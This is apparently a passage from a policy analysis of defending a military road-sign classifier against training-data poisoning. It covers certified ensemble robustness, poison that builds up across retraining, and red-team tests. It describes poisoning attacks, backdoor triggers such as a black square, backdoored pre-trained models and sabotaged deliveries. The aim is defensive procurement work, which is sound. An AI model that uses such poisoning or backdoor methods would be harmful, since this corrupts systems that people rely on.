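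Computing power is less of an obstacle for a classifier this small. In Wang and Feizi's tests, 16 narrow networks took about 2.4 milliseconds per photograph, which suggests roughly 7 milliseconds for 50 of them on similar hardware. For a language model, the computing power needed to run hundreds of copies could rule out a certificate. A contractor might offer instead to train a single small model to imitate the vote of all 50 networks. The certificate wouldn't cover that model, because a few poisoned photographs could change some of the answers it learned from.

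A more serious objection is that the limit of 20 reflects what a method from 2020 could achieve, not what an attacker would find difficult. A labeler who marks one sign every ten seconds gets through 20 in under four minutes. The contractor could meet every term while each of his suppliers could still exceed the limit.

An enemy may be able to poison training data without a supplier's help. ExecutiveGov cites an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point about adversaries who manipulate how their vehicles look in the images used to train target-recognition systems. If an enemy painted a false marking on all its trucks, honest photographers could collect hundreds of misleading images.

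Before choosing a number, the army should estimate how many photographs the least trusted person with access to them could change unnoticed. Otherwise it might choose a number only because it is achievable. If that person could change 300, a certificate for 20 doesn't protect against him. The army would then have to restrict his access, ask for a certificate that counts corrupted suppliers instead of changed photographs, or accept the risk openly. It should also ask for certified accuracy at several attack sizes, such as 1, 5, 10 and 20 photographs, so that the contractor can't tune the classifier to a single limit.

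Retraining creates a further problem because old poison stays in the data. Suppose the contractor adds 2,000 photographs every three months and retrains on everything collected so far. An attacker who plants five poisoned photographs in each delivery has 20 in the training set after a year. If the typical radius is still 20, the next delivery exceeds it by bringing the total to 25.

A larger training set supports more base models, but the extra models delay the failure by only three months. Under the contract, the certified radius is about one poisoned photograph for every 2,000 in the training set, so each new delivery could raise it by about one, while the attacker adds five poisoned photographs each time. The army would also have to set the number of base models for each retraining in advance, so that an attacker can't influence it through the size of a delivery.

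The limit of 20 therefore has to apply to all photographs still in the training set, not to each delivery separately. The contractor could remove old photographs when they stop being useful, along with any from a supplier that the army no longer trusts. The contract should also state in advance whether retraining counts as a contract modification or as ordinary maintenance, a question raised in the National Law Review article about model updates after the award. If it counts as maintenance, a contractor might replace a certified classifier with an uncertified one and claim to have met its obligations.

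### Testing with a red team

Instead of a certificate, or alongside one, the army could require a poisoning test by a red team, a group hired to act as the attacker. The team gets a copy of the training data and the same access a supplier would have, and adds poisoned photographs to the copy. The builder trains a classifier on the result, and the team measures how often it can make the classifier give the wrong output it wanted. The army then discards the poisoned copy. This requirement would fit easily into current US law, since Section 1512 already calls for testing standards.

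A red team can try attacks that the certificate doesn't cover. It can put stickers on stop signs, corrupt a supplier's entire delivery of 3,000 photographs, or start from a pre-trained model with a backdoor. It can also act as a dishonest builder and deliver a sabotaged classifier to see whether the army's acceptance checks catch it. If a supplier's staff find the planted photographs during a quality check before training begins, the army learns about a safeguard that the vote count can't measure.

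A successful attack proves the classifier has a weakness and shows how many photographs were enough to exploit it. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because another team might have succeeded. Wang and Feizi's 16-model ensemble withstood thousands of photographs poisoned with a one-pixel trigger but was vulnerable to a few dozen with a large black square, so a red team that tried only the one-pixel trigger would have missed the weakness.

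For a test photograph with a radius of 20, the certificate rules out every attack that adds or deletes up to 20 training photographs. A red team could never establish this by experiment, because there are too many possible sets of photographs to try.

The red team can, however, check whether the builder has implemented the certified method correctly. The army should first retrain all 50 base models on the same data with the same seeds, to make sure that rounding differences don't change them. The red team then adds one photograph to the training set, and the army retrains the models again with the same seeds. At least 49 of them should be exactly the same as before. If more than one has changed, some step probably used the whole training set.

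For the sign classifier, the red team could attack with 20, 100, 400 and 3,000 poisoned photographs. At 20, the certificate guarantees the output for about half of the test photographs, so if the team changes a guaranteed output, the builder or his software did not follow the procedure. The larger attacks and the stickers deserve most of the team's time, because the army has no proof about either.
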